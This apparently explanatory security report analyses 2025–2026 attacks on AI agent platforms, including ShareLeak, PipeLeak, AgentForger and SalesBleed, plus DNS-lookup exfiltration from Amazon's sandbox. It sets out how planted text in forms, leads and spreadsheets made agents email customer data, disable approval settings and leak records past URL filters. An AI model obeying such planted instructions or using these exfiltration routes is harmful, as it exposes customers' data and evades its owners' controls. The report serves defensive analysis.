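AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* repeated the claim beneath its headline. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, also called the flaw "AI-driven" in a title, *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026).

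Other flaws have scored higher than BodySnatcher, so its severity score does not show that it was the worst. ServiceNow rated it 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0, slightly below the 9.4 that Noma gave ForcedLeak. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, lists a 2025 flaw that scored 9.6 in software that connects AI models to tools. By August 2026, ServiceNow had patched three more flaws in its AI Platform that scored 10.0, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026), though despite the product's name, these flaws may not involve AI agents.

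AppOmni's claim is stronger if "most severe" refers to what an attacker could do. Noma's attack on Agentforce extracted email addresses from leads, while Costello's gave him full control of a company's ServiceNow instance. However, AppOmni does not rank BodySnatcher against other flaws, and the post containing the claim also advertises AgentGuard.

Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*, points out that the attack came from traditional faults such as a shared secret and needed no clever prompt injection. Calling the cause "AI-driven" is misleading, because a model that separated data from instructions perfectly would still have carried out Costello's request. Costello told The Stack that he discovered the flaw without AI tools and used them only to help write it up.

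The label is fairer as a description of the damage. The impersonation led only to one-way messages to a help desk when no agent was involved, but to an administrator account when one was. AppOmni's post also makes the more modest claim that AI agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", which its evidence supports.

ServiceNow's classification of the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" in the CVE entry also points to the agent's powers, since the catalogue of weaknesses has separate categories for hard-coded passwords and faulty authentication. TechInformed takes this as a sign that the old principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs, still explains what went wrong. An example agent did not need a tool that could create administrators. If ServiceNow had limited that tool to tickets, an impostor could still have done harm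 with it but could not have used it to take over the instance.

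## Form-based attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce, April 2026

On April 15, 2026, Capsule Security (2026), a Tel Aviv startup founded in 2025, announced prompt injection flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. It called the Microsoft attack ShareLeak and the Salesforce attack PipeLeak. Unlike BodySnatcher, both attacks depended on planted text. An outsider typed instructions into a public web form, and an agent emailed customer data to the outsider.

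The announcement, which also covers Capsule's product launch and $7 million funding round, only outlines the attacks. Two news articles from the same day describe the steps. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) draws on research that Capsule shared before publication. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds an interview with Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive.

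### ShareLeak

Capsule tested an attack on a Copilot Studio agent that processed entries from a SharePoint form. The researchers put their instructions in an ordinary comment field. VentureBeat reports that in Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio joined the field's text to the agent's system instructions without sanitizing it.

Software that runs a chat model usually labels each part of the context with a role, and models give the most weight to text under the system label. The text planted in the comment field imitated a system message, so the model followed a stranger's comment as if the agent's builder had written it.

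Such labels help only if outsiders can't forge them. A platform can strip fake labels from a form entry before the model reads it, much as a website removes code from visitors' comments. That would have stopped this disguise from working, but an attacker could still have asked for the customer list in plain English.

The agent then searched its connected SharePoint Lists, which are tables where a company might keep customer details. It collected names, addresses and phone numbers and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook. No employee had to do anything, so ShareLeak was a zero-click attack, like Zenity's emails to its replica of the McKinsey agent a year earlier.

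Zenity had first asked its agent what it was connected to. The accounts of ShareLeak include no such step, presumably because Capsule was attacking an agent it had set up itself. A real attacker would have to guess which lists the agent could read, or word the request loosely and leave the search to the orchestrator.

How much data was at risk depended on what the agent was connected to. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that organisations were cloning human user accounts for their agents, and that the agents then use far more permissions than a person would. An agent that sorts customer comments has little need for the full customer list, but a builder who connects it with a broad account may expose that list.

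### PipeLeak

The Agentforce attack, like ForcedLeak, started from a public lead form. The planted text stayed in the CRM until an employee asked the agent to review or process the lead. The agent then followed the planted instructions as part of that task. According to CSO Online, it fetched lead records through a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed them to an outside address.

ForcedLeak had sent its data out in an image address. PipeLeak used the agent's own email tool, which Trusted URLs does not control.

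| Step | ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | PipeLeak (Agentforce) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker wrote | The comment field of a SharePoint form | A public lead form |
| What started the agent | The form entry | An employee's request to review or process the lead |
| How the text took effect | It posed as a system message | The agent treated it as part of the employee's task |
| What the agent read | Customer details in connected SharePoint Lists | Lead records, many at a time |
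| How the data left | The agent's Outlook action | The agent's email tool |
| What warning anyone had | A safety mechanism flagged the request but did not stop it | The employee saw no sign that data had left |

Capsule reported no cap on the number of records. "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM," Paz told VentureBeat. The published details support a narrower claim, because the demonstration retrieved leads and neither article mentions contracts, support cases or other kinds of record. Neither article says how many leads the test database held. If it held a few dozen, the agent could have sent them all without reaching a limit that would matter at a company with 200,000. Zenity's agent could send only as many records per run as fitted in one email.

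The theft of a full list of leads would be serious because a competitor could use it to approach every prospect a company has. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, the security firm Adversa AI's profile of the platform, notes that agents can combine outbound email with all the permissions of the user they run for. A sales director who asks an agent about one planted lead therefore exposes more than a junior salesperson who can see only one region.

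The company might not have noticed the theft any sooner than the employee did. According to Adversa AI, Agentforce runs no dedicated prompt injection filter by default, and exporting events to a company's security monitoring system requires a paid add-on. Adversa AI suggests an alert for large CRM searches that follow an outside form submission. That would suit PipeLeak well, but the alert would have to link the search to the lead the agent had just read rather than to the time of the submission, because weeks can pass before an employee asks about a planted lead.

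### Why data-loss prevention did not stop the Outlook message

None of the data-loss prevention (DLP) controls, which are meant to keep sensitive information from leaving a company, reacted to ShareLeak. According to VentureBeat, this was because the message went out through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

The article doesn't specify which kind of DLP was running, and two kinds could have applied. One is Copilot Studio's data policies, which let administrators sort connectors into groups and forbid an agent to combine connectors from different groups. Such a policy might stop an agent from copying customer records to a social media account. But SharePoint and Outlook are both standard office tools, and a company whose agent reads form entries and sends emails about them has to allow the two together. ShareLeak moved data between systems that the policy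 would normally let an agent connect.

Other DLP software inspects the content of messages for patterns such as card numbers. ShareLeak's email contained names, addresses and phone numbers, which also appear in the signature of almost every business email. A rule that blocked any message with a phone number would stop nearly all of the company's mail. Blocking only messages with more than 50 phone numbers might have caught a bulk theft, but an attacker could ask for smaller batches.

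The two kinds of control check the email's route and its contents, but neither checks who wanted it sent. Carter Rees, a vice president at the company Reputation, described the agent to VentureBeat as a confused deputy acting for the attacker. The builder had authorised the Outlook action for company business, and the attacker supplied a new recipient and contents.

VentureBeat advises companies to let agents that process form entries send email only to the company's own domains. This would have stopped ShareLeak, and it is a minor restriction if the agent only has to notify staff of new entries. It does not work for an agent that replies to the people who fill in the form. Limiting the agent to the address on the form would not help either, because in an attack that address belongs to the attacker. The builder would instead have to restrict what the emails contain, for example by having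 the agent choose from fixed replies.

### Whether the data left before or after the patch

VentureBeat's headline could suggest that the theft still worked after Microsoft's fix. The website Claw Times read it this way and, under the heading "The Patch That Didn't Hold", reported that a "four-month-old patch" had not fully prevented exfiltration.

The article under VentureBeat's headline supports a different reading. It reports that during Capsule's testing, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the data left anyway. It describes no test after Microsoft patched the flaw on January 15, 2026. CSO Online also reports that the data left despite a warning, but does not connect this with the patch. Claw Times cites no further test for its conclusion. The patch was three months old at the time, not four.

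Capsule describes ShareLeak as "patched" in its announcement and does not claim that the patch failed. Capsule sells a product that blocks agents' harmful actions as they happen, so it would have had a strong incentive to publicize a failed patch. VentureBeat also tells companies to search for signs of attack between November 24, when Capsule found the flaw, and January 15, an end date that makes sense only if the patch worked.

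There is therefore evidence that a warning failed before the patch, but none that the patch itself failed. The evidence also doesn't establish how strong the patch is, because the accounts of ShareLeak mention no retest like the one Zenity did in 2025, let alone one with different wording.

VentureBeat's start date of November 24 is less sensible than its end date, because Capsule found the flaw that day and the flaw must have existed earlier. A company that wants to know whether anyone attacked its agent should start from the day it connected the agent to a public form.

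The warning makes ShareLeak weak evidence for Zenity's prediction that reworded instructions would get past Microsoft's filter. Something in Microsoft's defenses recognised the request, but the software still let the agent continue. The accounts don't identify the mechanism or explain why it didn't block the request. It may have been set only to record suspicious text, as ServiceNow's filter can be, or the score it gave the request may have been below the blocking threshold. ShareLeak does support Zenity's broader point that the filter was not enough.

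The data leaks that Capsule described happened in its own tests, but some summaries give the impression that criminals had stolen data. One example is OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

### The public record of CVE-2026-21520

The sources mostly agree on the dates. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026) and VentureBeat date Capsule's discovery of the flaw to November 24, while Claw Times says the firm reported it to Microsoft that day. Capsule could have done both on the same day. The dates for the CVE number come from its record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

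| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw and, by one account, reports it |
| December 5, 2025 | Microsoft confirms it |
| December 30, 2025 | Microsoft reserves the CVE number |
| January 15, 2026 | Microsoft patches Copilot Studio |
| January 22, 2026 | Microsoft publishes CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 |
| April 15, 2026 | Capsule publishes its research |

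Microsoft patched the flaw 52 days after the first of these dates, compared with 62 days after Zenity's report. It made the change on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

Capsule called Microsoft's decision to issue a CVE for a prompt injection in an agent platform "highly unusual", according to VentureBeat. EchoLeak had received a CVE in 2025, with a higher severity score of 9.3, but it targeted an assistant that Microsoft itself configures. Microsoft took responsibility for the Copilot Studio flaw even though it could have argued that the customer had connected a public form to private lists and an email action.

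Microsoft classed the flaw as command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input without neutralising the special characters in it. The category fits the fake system message, since a program can find and remove an imitation role label, but it fits plain-English instructions poorly because they contain nothing comparable to remove. David C makes the same objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Microsoft has not described its patch in the CVE record, so the category is at best a hint about what the patch changed.

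The CVE record also gave customers little to act on. It describes a flaw that let an attacker without an account view sensitive information over the network, but doesn't mention prompt injection, SharePoint or Capsule. Capsule published its findings 83 days after the record appeared. Until then, an administrator reading the record could not have known to check agents connected to forms. The CVE gave the flaw a common name, but customers learned how the attack worked from Capsule and the press.

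In its January 24 assessment, CISA recorded no exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as "total", its highest category, which covers complete control of the software or complete disclosure of its data. Automation is plausible, since a script can submit the same text to thousands of forms. The finding of no exploitation offers limited reassurance, because CISA made it two days after the CVE appeared and almost three months before the method became public, and because a theft would have looked like ordinary email from the company's own account.

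### Salesforce's first answer

Capsule's researchers told CSO Online that Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the data exfiltration route "configuration-specific". Salesforce pointed to an optional setting that requires human confirmation for the agent's emails. It had not issued a CVE or an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published its findings.

Salesforce accepted that a stranger's text could redirect its agent, but argued that the text could do harm only because of how the customer had set up the email action. This describes the attack chain accurately, since an agent without an email tool, or with one that required approval, would not have sent the leads in the way Capsule showed.

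Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* had also described a shared responsibility model and told administrators that "it's up to you to configure Agentforce securely". In its August 2025 notices, Salesforce had recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built.

But by the end of 2024, Salesforce was telling the people who design Agentforce conversations that "We never automatically send an email, update, or delete any data" without a review by the user. A customer who relied on this would have seen no reason to look for a confirmation setting. The best-practices guide doesn't make the danger obvious either. The built-in protections it lists include limits on topics and detection of harmful or toxic language, but a polite request to email some leads would probably pass both.

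Capsule objected to the answer. Paz told VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." In his view, a person would just be clicking through the agent's actions. CSO Online also reports that the researchers considered the defaults insecure and argued that a system built for automation should not let untrusted input redefine an agent's goals.

Paz's remark overstates what Salesforce had asked for. A company could have stopped PipeLeak by requiring approval only for emails, or even only for emails to outsiders, while the agent went on reading and summarising leads by itself. The employee in PipeLeak was already using the agent when it tried to send the message, so a confirmation box showing an unfamiliar recipient and a long list of other prospects would have given them a good chance of noticing the problem. Capsule sells an automated alternative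 to such approvals, in which small language models judge each tool call before it runs.

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, which sells a competing approach, told VentureBeat that analysing an agent's intent "will sometimes work" but cannot always work. He prefers to track what the agent has done. ShareLeak would be hard to detect that way too, because many agents normally search a SharePoint List and then send an Outlook message. The monitor would have to trace the request to a stranger's comment.

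The objection to the defaults is stronger, although no vendor can fully meet it as the researchers phrased it. Nobody has a dependable way to stop untrusted text from influencing a model's goals, but vendors can decide what an agent may do by default. If agents need approval to send email unless a customer changes that setting, customers have to choose the risk of unapproved email instead of being exposed to it without knowing.

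### The new default for email actions

Salesforce appears to have accepted at least part of this argument within hours. After VentureBeat's article came out, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for email-based agent actions. Claw Times relays the statement and attributes it to VentureBeat.

Adversa AI's profile of Agentforce, which was online in August 2026, gives some independent support. It lists confirmation as the default for the email actions that Salesforce supplies, but says customer-built custom actions still send email without approval unless the customer turns confirmation on for each one.

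The date the default changed is harder to establish. The ten standard actions Salesforce named in August 2025 did not include a general tool for sending email, but the second of those notices said the measure applied to all standard Agentforce actions. Some of Salesforce's email actions may therefore have required approval well before Capsule's announcement, in which case the spokesperson was partly describing an existing rule.

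The new default covers standard actions but not custom ones built by customers, and according to Adversa AI, PipeLeak exploited an email tool on a custom subagent. If Adversa AI is right, the default alone would not have stopped the attack as Capsule performed it, and the fix must lie in something else Salesforce did to remediate the "specific scenario". Salesforce did not explain what that was in the statement relayed by Claw Times. Adversa AI also reports that Salesforce still disputes that PipeLeak affected the platform itself.

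An administrator can check a company's exposure by listing every action that can send a message outside the company, including those that colleagues have built, and confirming that each one waits for approval. VentureBeat recommends requiring approval for external messages as an interim measure, along with reviewing every Agentforce automation that starts from a public form.

On September 1, 2026, Microsoft published a roadmap entry for a similar control, a setting that would let Copilot Studio builders require a person to approve or deny a particular tool's calls, such as sending email. Microsoft calls this a deterministic guardrail because the software enforces it regardless of the agent's instructions. The feature was still in development in September, and builders would have to turn it on for each tool.

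The setting would also suit PipeLeak's kind of agent better than ShareLeak's, because Microsoft plans to show approval requests in the channel where the agent is deployed, such as Teams. An employee who has just asked an agent about a lead can answer the request there. When a stranger's form submission starts the agent, nobody is in the conversation, so the company would have to assign someone to watch for requests, and a form submitted on Friday night might not get a reply until Monday.

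## Findings on Amazon, Google and OpenAI agent builders, March to July 2026

ShareLeak and PipeLeak both began with text that a stranger entered in a web form. Between March and July 2026, security firms also published findings on agent platforms from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, where the weakness was in the software the vendors had built around the model. Amazon's code sandbox was less isolated than advertised, and prompt injection could help an attacker exploit this. Google ran code from separate agents in one shared environment, a flaw that did not involve prompt injection. OpenAI's agent builder acted on instructions contained in a link, which was mainly an old kind of web flaw.

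### How a domain-name lookup carries data out

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents. One of its components, Code Interpreter, runs programs that the agent's model writes. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the average order value, the model writes a short program to calculate it, which is more reliable than having the model produce the answer without running code.

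Code written by a model may be harmful, so AWS let customers limit its network access. Public mode allows full internet access, and VPC mode connects the code to a private network the customer controls. Sandbox mode needed almost no setup, and AWS originally advertised it as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) reported on March 16 that sandboxed code could still look up any domain name on the internet.

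A lookup turns a domain name into the numeric address of a server. A program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the address. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the domain's name server, which the domain's owner can run. The owner can therefore see which names under the domain other people's programs look up.

A hostile program can steal a phone number by adding it to the front of a name in the attacker's domain and looking up the result. The resolver passes the whole name to the attacker's name server, which logs it. The program never connects to the attacker's server directly, so blocking ordinary connections doesn't help. The attacker can also send a command back by encoding it in the numeric address in the reply.

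The channel is slow. BeyondTrust fitted at most 60 characters of encoded data into each lookup, so a one-megabyte customer list would take about 22,000 lookups, though a password or access key would need only one or two. Zenity's later SalesBleed attack on Agentforce also used network lookups.

### BeyondTrust's poisoned spreadsheet

BeyondTrust demonstrated the flaw with a spreadsheet that contained planted instructions. When the agent read the file, the model treated the instructions as part of its task and wrote a program that fetched commands from the researchers' server through lookups. The researchers used the program to copy three test files from Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. The files contained invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures.

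The indirect prompt injection in the spreadsheet exploited an ordinary isolation flaw, the open lookups. A malicious software package could have exploited the same flaw, and Code Interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages. BeyondTrust does not report how often a model followed the spreadsheet's instructions.

The damage also depended on the interpreter's role, the set of permissions under which its programs run. AWS's starter toolkit for developers creates roles automatically. According to BeyondTrust, the toolkit's default role could read every S3 storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's AWS account, and other published examples used the same role.

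Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the toolkit's roles also gave each agent access to the account's other agents. The researchers used one agent to download another agent's software and find the identifier of its memory, where AgentCore keeps past conversations. The first agent's role let it read or alter any memory whose identifier it knew. To exploit this weakness in the default permissions, an attacker would first have had to take over one agent, by prompt injection or some other means.

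AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Developers can write narrower roles, but the toolkit appeals to them mainly because it saves them this kind of work.

### Amazon's change of position

BeyondTrust reported the lookups on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced them three days later. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had withdrawn it by November 17, citing "other factors" and promising a more robust solution. Unit 42 independently found the same channel and reported it to AWS on the day BeyondTrust learned of the withdrawal.

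On December 23, AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change its description of sandbox mode rather than fix the behaviour. AWS rated the severity at 7.5 and gave the researcher, Kinnaird McQuade, a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. Microsoft had paid Zenity $8,000 for its attack on Copilot Studio.

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandboxed programs needed lookups to reach S3. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as providing "limited external network access". Programs must look up Amazon's own names to reach S3, but that doesn't explain why they should be able to look up names outside Amazon.

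AWS closed that gap on April 15, 2026, 226 days after BeyondTrust reported it and 30 days after BeyondTrust published its findings. The timing suggests that publicity influenced AWS, though AWS may also have needed the time to build the sturdier fix it had mentioned in November.

AWS had been advising customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. Cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala tested that advice on April 26 in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). His sandboxed program could no longer look up outside domain names, but his program in VPC mode could, even though its network had no route to the internet. A VPC's standard resolver answers queries about any domain unless the customer adds a DNS firewall, which checks lookups against an allowlist. Once Gebala added one, the outside lookups failed. His test shows that DNS was an open channel, but he did not complete a theft because he set up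 no server to receive stolen data.

A customer who moved from the sandbox to VPC mode and skipped the firewall therefore has a leak that the sandbox no longer has. An automated AWS check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, could give this customer false confidence. It marks interpreters in public or sandbox mode as non-compliant, but it tests only the mode, not whether a firewall filters lookups.

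Sonrai Security's *Global S3* showed that there is still another way out of the sandbox. A sandboxed program could read and write S3 storage belonging to anyone, including an attacker, without needing a role. Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability, because access to S3 is a documented feature and AWS can't know which storage areas each customer needs. Salesforce's image policy had the same weakness when it allowed images from all of Amazon's cloud domain. Customers can close the S3 route by using VPC mode with a rule that permits only named storage areas.

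The lookup flaw has no CVE because, according to Gebala, it was classified as documented behaviour. AWS (2026) published CVE-2026-18830 for another AgentCore flaw, which let a signed-in user run an agent's tools directly, bypassing the model and its security controls. AWS fixed that flaw on its own servers by July 31. ServiceNow had made a similar distinction when it gave BodySnatcher a CVE but responded to the ticket attack with documentation.

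### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can use "Code Blocks" to add Python code to an agent, for example to check an account number before the conversation continues. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), published on July 7, describes how a person allowed to edit one such agent could take control of others.

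Google ran the code from all the agents in a customer's Google Cloud project in a single environment that Google managed. That environment also contained the file that executed each Code Block, and any Code Block could overwrite it. Varonis wrote a Code Block that replaced the file with an altered version, which then ran whenever any agent in the project used a Code Block.

The altered file could read the full conversation, send it to an outside server and make the agent display any message. For example, an attacker could have made a bank's chatbot ask customers to log in again and then collected their passwords. After altering the file, the attacker could restore the original Code Block so that the agent's settings looked normal while the altered file kept running. Google's logs recorded neither the overwritten file nor the added code.

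The attack exploited failures of isolation and access control and did not try to influence the model. It required permission to update an agent's playbooks, the workflows that contain Code Blocks. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis says an attacker could control "every agent in the same GCP project", but its method reached only agents that used Code Blocks.

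The shared environment was part of Google's design, and customers could neither inspect it nor turn the sharing off. They could decide who was allowed to edit agents, but anyone with that permission could run code in the same environment as every other agent. Someone granting it might have thought it only allowed changes to what a chatbot says.

Varonis also found that the shared environment had unrestricted internet access. Google's VPC Service Controls are meant to keep data inside a company's protected services, but the environment was outside that boundary. A customer who had set up the controls could still have lost data through a Code Block.

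Varonis reported its findings in November 2025. Google released an initial fix in April 2026 and completed the work in June. Google told Axios that it knew of no customer compromise and that "No customer action is required" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis says that both companies recommend checking past playbook updates for anything suspicious. These statements are compatible because customers have nothing to install but may still want to know whether someone attacked them before June. The update that planted the code would appear in a customer's audit logs, but the customer would need to know which updates were legitimate to recognize it.

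Google did not assign the flaw a CVE, although two related flaws in Dialogflow CX have one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes a flaw that let developers who could edit an agent's connections to outside services gain access to the whole project. Google fixed it in February 2025. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes a flaw that could potentially let a user with certain roles take over a project by importing a malicious playbook. Google patched it on March 15, 2026. Google fixed both on its own servers, so having nothing for customers to install does not explain why the other flaw has no CVE.

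### A link that built an agent in ChatGPT

OpenAI's workspace agents can read and act on a company's email, chat and files, and can run on a schedule. An employee creates one in ChatGPT by describing it to an AI builder, which sets it up. The employee is supposed to review the agent's tools and approval settings before publishing it.

Zenity Labs found that a web link could contain the description. When an employee who was signed in to ChatGPT clicked the link, the builder page opened and immediately submitted the text as if the employee had typed it. The attack, which Zenity Labs named AgentForger, also required the employee to have access to workspace agents and at least one account, such as Outlook, connected to ChatGPT. It needed one click, while Zenity's emails to its Copilot Studio agent worked without any.

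In Zenity Labs' test, the link contained instructions for the builder to create an agent, attach the accounts the employee had already connected, and publish it. By default, agents need human confirmation before they take actions such as sending email. The instructions included turning this confirmation off for Outlook, and the builder did so. It also set up several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes, and started a preview. The preview was live, so the agent began acting on the employee's real accounts.

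From then on, the agent checked the employee's inbox for instructions from the researchers and emailed back the results. Zenity Labs had it search company files, where it found a term sheet for an acquisition and a list of employees with their pay. It also found passwords in Slack messages and sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name with a link to a fake login page.

Zenity Labs classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or page makes a signed-in person's browser do something the person did not intend. AgentForger also fits a broad definition of prompt injection, because the builder followed an attacker's text instead of the user's wishes. Zenity's label is more useful because ChatGPT presented the text to the builder as the employee's own request. As in BodySnatcher, the model did not have to mistake data for instructions. The later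 emails did not have to trick the agent either, since its standing instructions were to obey them.

The link opened the builder in the employee's browser, and the attacker's instructions arrived in the employee's inbox. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the forged agent invisible, and Zenity Labs says the victim had no sign of it, but both descriptions seem too strong. However, an employee who closed the page and ignored some odd emails might still have missed the agent for a long time.

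Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on June 8 by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the flaw public on July 23. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

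Zenity Labs had identified a second cause: the builder let written instructions change an agent's approval settings. None of these accounts mentions a change to this behaviour. If the builder still allows it, an employee who copies a ready-made agent description from a website could unknowingly turn off human confirmation. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring a person to change the setting with a button that the builder cannot press.

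### Shared components compared with poisoned records

| | AgentCore sandbox | Dialogflow CX | ChatGPT workspace agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the exposure | A sandbox that allowed lookups of any domain | A code environment shared across a project | A builder that acted with the employee's account |
| What an attacker needed | A way to run code, such as a poisoned file | Permission to edit one agent | One click by a signed-in employee |
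| Kind of flaw | Isolation flaw, reachable by prompt injection | Isolation and access flaw | Request forgery that delivered a prompt |
| Time from report to full fix | Seven and a half months | About seven months | Four days |

A company can limit the damage from a poisoned record by giving the agent that reads it fewer tools and less data. This would not have contained the Dialogflow flaw, because an attacker could have used an agent that only gave out a clinic's opening hours to reach one that discussed patients' insurance. Putting the two agents in separate projects would have isolated them but would have required more administration. AgentForger did not need an existing agent, so even an employee who had never built one could have ended up with a dangerous one.

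Shared components are easier for a vendor to repair. Google could stop Code Blocks from interfering with one another, and OpenAI could remove a feature of its links, without making customers' agents much less useful. Salesforce can't block lead descriptions in the same way because a sales agent has to read them. Far fewer people could exploit the Dialogflow flaw, since normally only a company's developers can edit its agents.

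An attacker can also combine the two, as BeyondTrust did when it used a poisoned spreadsheet to exploit the sandbox. AWS blocked the lookups but did nothing to stop a model from following instructions in such a file. Sonrai Security later used another malicious file to start a hostile program in the repaired sandbox, and the program sent its results out through S3.

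## The same lead form a year later: SalesBleed in Agentforce and Slack, September 2026

Salesforce, like Amazon, closed one route for stolen data, and researchers then found another. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce began using its Trusted URLs control to remove unapproved web addresses from its agents' answers. On September 24, 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce that also started from a public lead form and got customer data past that control.

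Zenity Labs reported three problems. The Trusted URLs check missed some addresses, so an employee's browser could send CRM data to an attacker while loading an image. Slack could leak the same data when it generated a link preview. Agentforce could also post in a company's Slack discussions without anyone's approval, which let an outsider use the agent for phishing.

### Which records the agent could reach

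The attacker filled in a Web-to-Lead form containing planted instructions, and Salesforce stored the entry as an ordinary lead. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, written for a Russian security news site, that nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then treated the planted text as part of its task and searched other records.

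The agent searched the CRM records through a subagent called General CRM, which has a tool named Query Records. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that this subagent could read the Accounts table as well as the Leads table in Zenity's test environment. A lead is someone who might buy, while an account is usually a company the seller already deals with. Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses.

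Noma's ForcedLeak test had extracted only the email addresses of leads, although the firm said other records were at risk too. Zenity's result supports that claim for account records. The possible damage is also more serious, because a competitor who knows what each customer pays can undercut the seller on its largest deals.

Zenity wrote, in a passage quoted by Poireault, that the planted text "could have asked for anything" that Query Records could reach. In a typical General CRM deployment, that includes contacts as well as accounts, provided the employee has permission to access them.

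### Why one lead could work many times

Each email that Zenity sent to its Copilot Studio agent in 2025 started a single run, but a planted lead stays in the Leads table. Antipov points out that every new query about the lead gave its instructions another chance to work.

One salesperson may ask for a summary of a lead when it arrives, another may prepare for a call a week later, and a manager may review the lead at the end of the month. A model that ignores the planted text the first time may follow it on a later query. For illustration, if each query independently had a 20% chance of triggering the theft, five queries would give the attacker a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

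Later queries may also be more valuable to the attacker, who doesn't need to know who will ask or when. The agent reads with the permissions of whoever is asking, so a lead that exposes little data when a junior salesperson opens it could expose much more when the manager does.

Salesforce can correct the software that checks addresses, but instructions already in a customer's CRM will remain there. Even if they can no longer send data out by the old route, they could still distort an agent's summary of a lead or prompt it to use another tool.

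### The address check and the misleading notice

To remove unapproved addresses from an agent's answer, the software must find each address in the text, identify its domain, and check that domain against the allowlist. Antipov reports that the Trusted URLs check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences. The employee's browser interprets addresses by its own rules, so it could still use an address that the check had misread.

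Filters often fail in this way when they interpret text differently from the program they protect. Developers can reduce the risk by making both use the same rules, or by having the filter discard any text it can't interpret with certainty. The second approach also removes some harmless links that employees may need.

The Trusted URLs check gives the same result however the attacker words the instructions, but it also repeats any mistake it makes in reading an address. An attacker who learns which addresses it misreads can use them against any customer whose agent follows the planted text. The vendor's fix then blocks those addresses for every customer at once, whereas retraining a classifier only changes how likely an attack is to succeed.

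Zenity's agent put the stolen data into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the data out. Agentforce could still show the employee a notice that security policies had blocked the content, which would have reassured the employee when the company needed someone to report the theft.

The notice would not have helped investigators much either. A genuine prospect may include their own company's web address, which is unlikely to be on the seller's allowlist. If an answer repeated that address, Trusted URLs might remove it and show a similar message. A company looking for past attacks could therefore find many harmless notices and have no obvious way to tell which one came from an attack.

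Antipov compares the late notice to a flaw found the same month in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, where data could reach an attacker's server before the user gave permission. ShareLeak had a related weakness in which Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request but the data was still sent out.

### What the browser sent

Poireault calls the method "DNS-based", while Antipov describes an image request that reached the attacker's server. The two descriptions are compatible because a browser has to look up a server's name before requesting an image from it. That lookup can itself carry data, as it did in BeyondTrust's attack on the AgentCore sandbox.

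A full domain name can contain at most 253 characters. If each account's company name and deal size take up 30, one lookup could carry about eight accounts, or fewer after allowing for the attacker's own domain and any encoding. That is a small part of a large CRM, but those accounts could be worth stealing if the planted text specified the biggest deals. An answer can also contain more than one image, so it could leak more accounts than fit in a single lookup.

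Neither Antipov nor Poireault explains how the request got past the Salesforce page's content security policy. This policy was the last barrier in ForcedLeak, and Noma needed a domain on Salesforce's own list to pass it. The lookup alone may have been enough. The policy controls what a browser may load, but browsers sometimes look up server names in advance to save time, and such a lookup could carry data even if the browser never fetched the image.

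### Link previews in Slack

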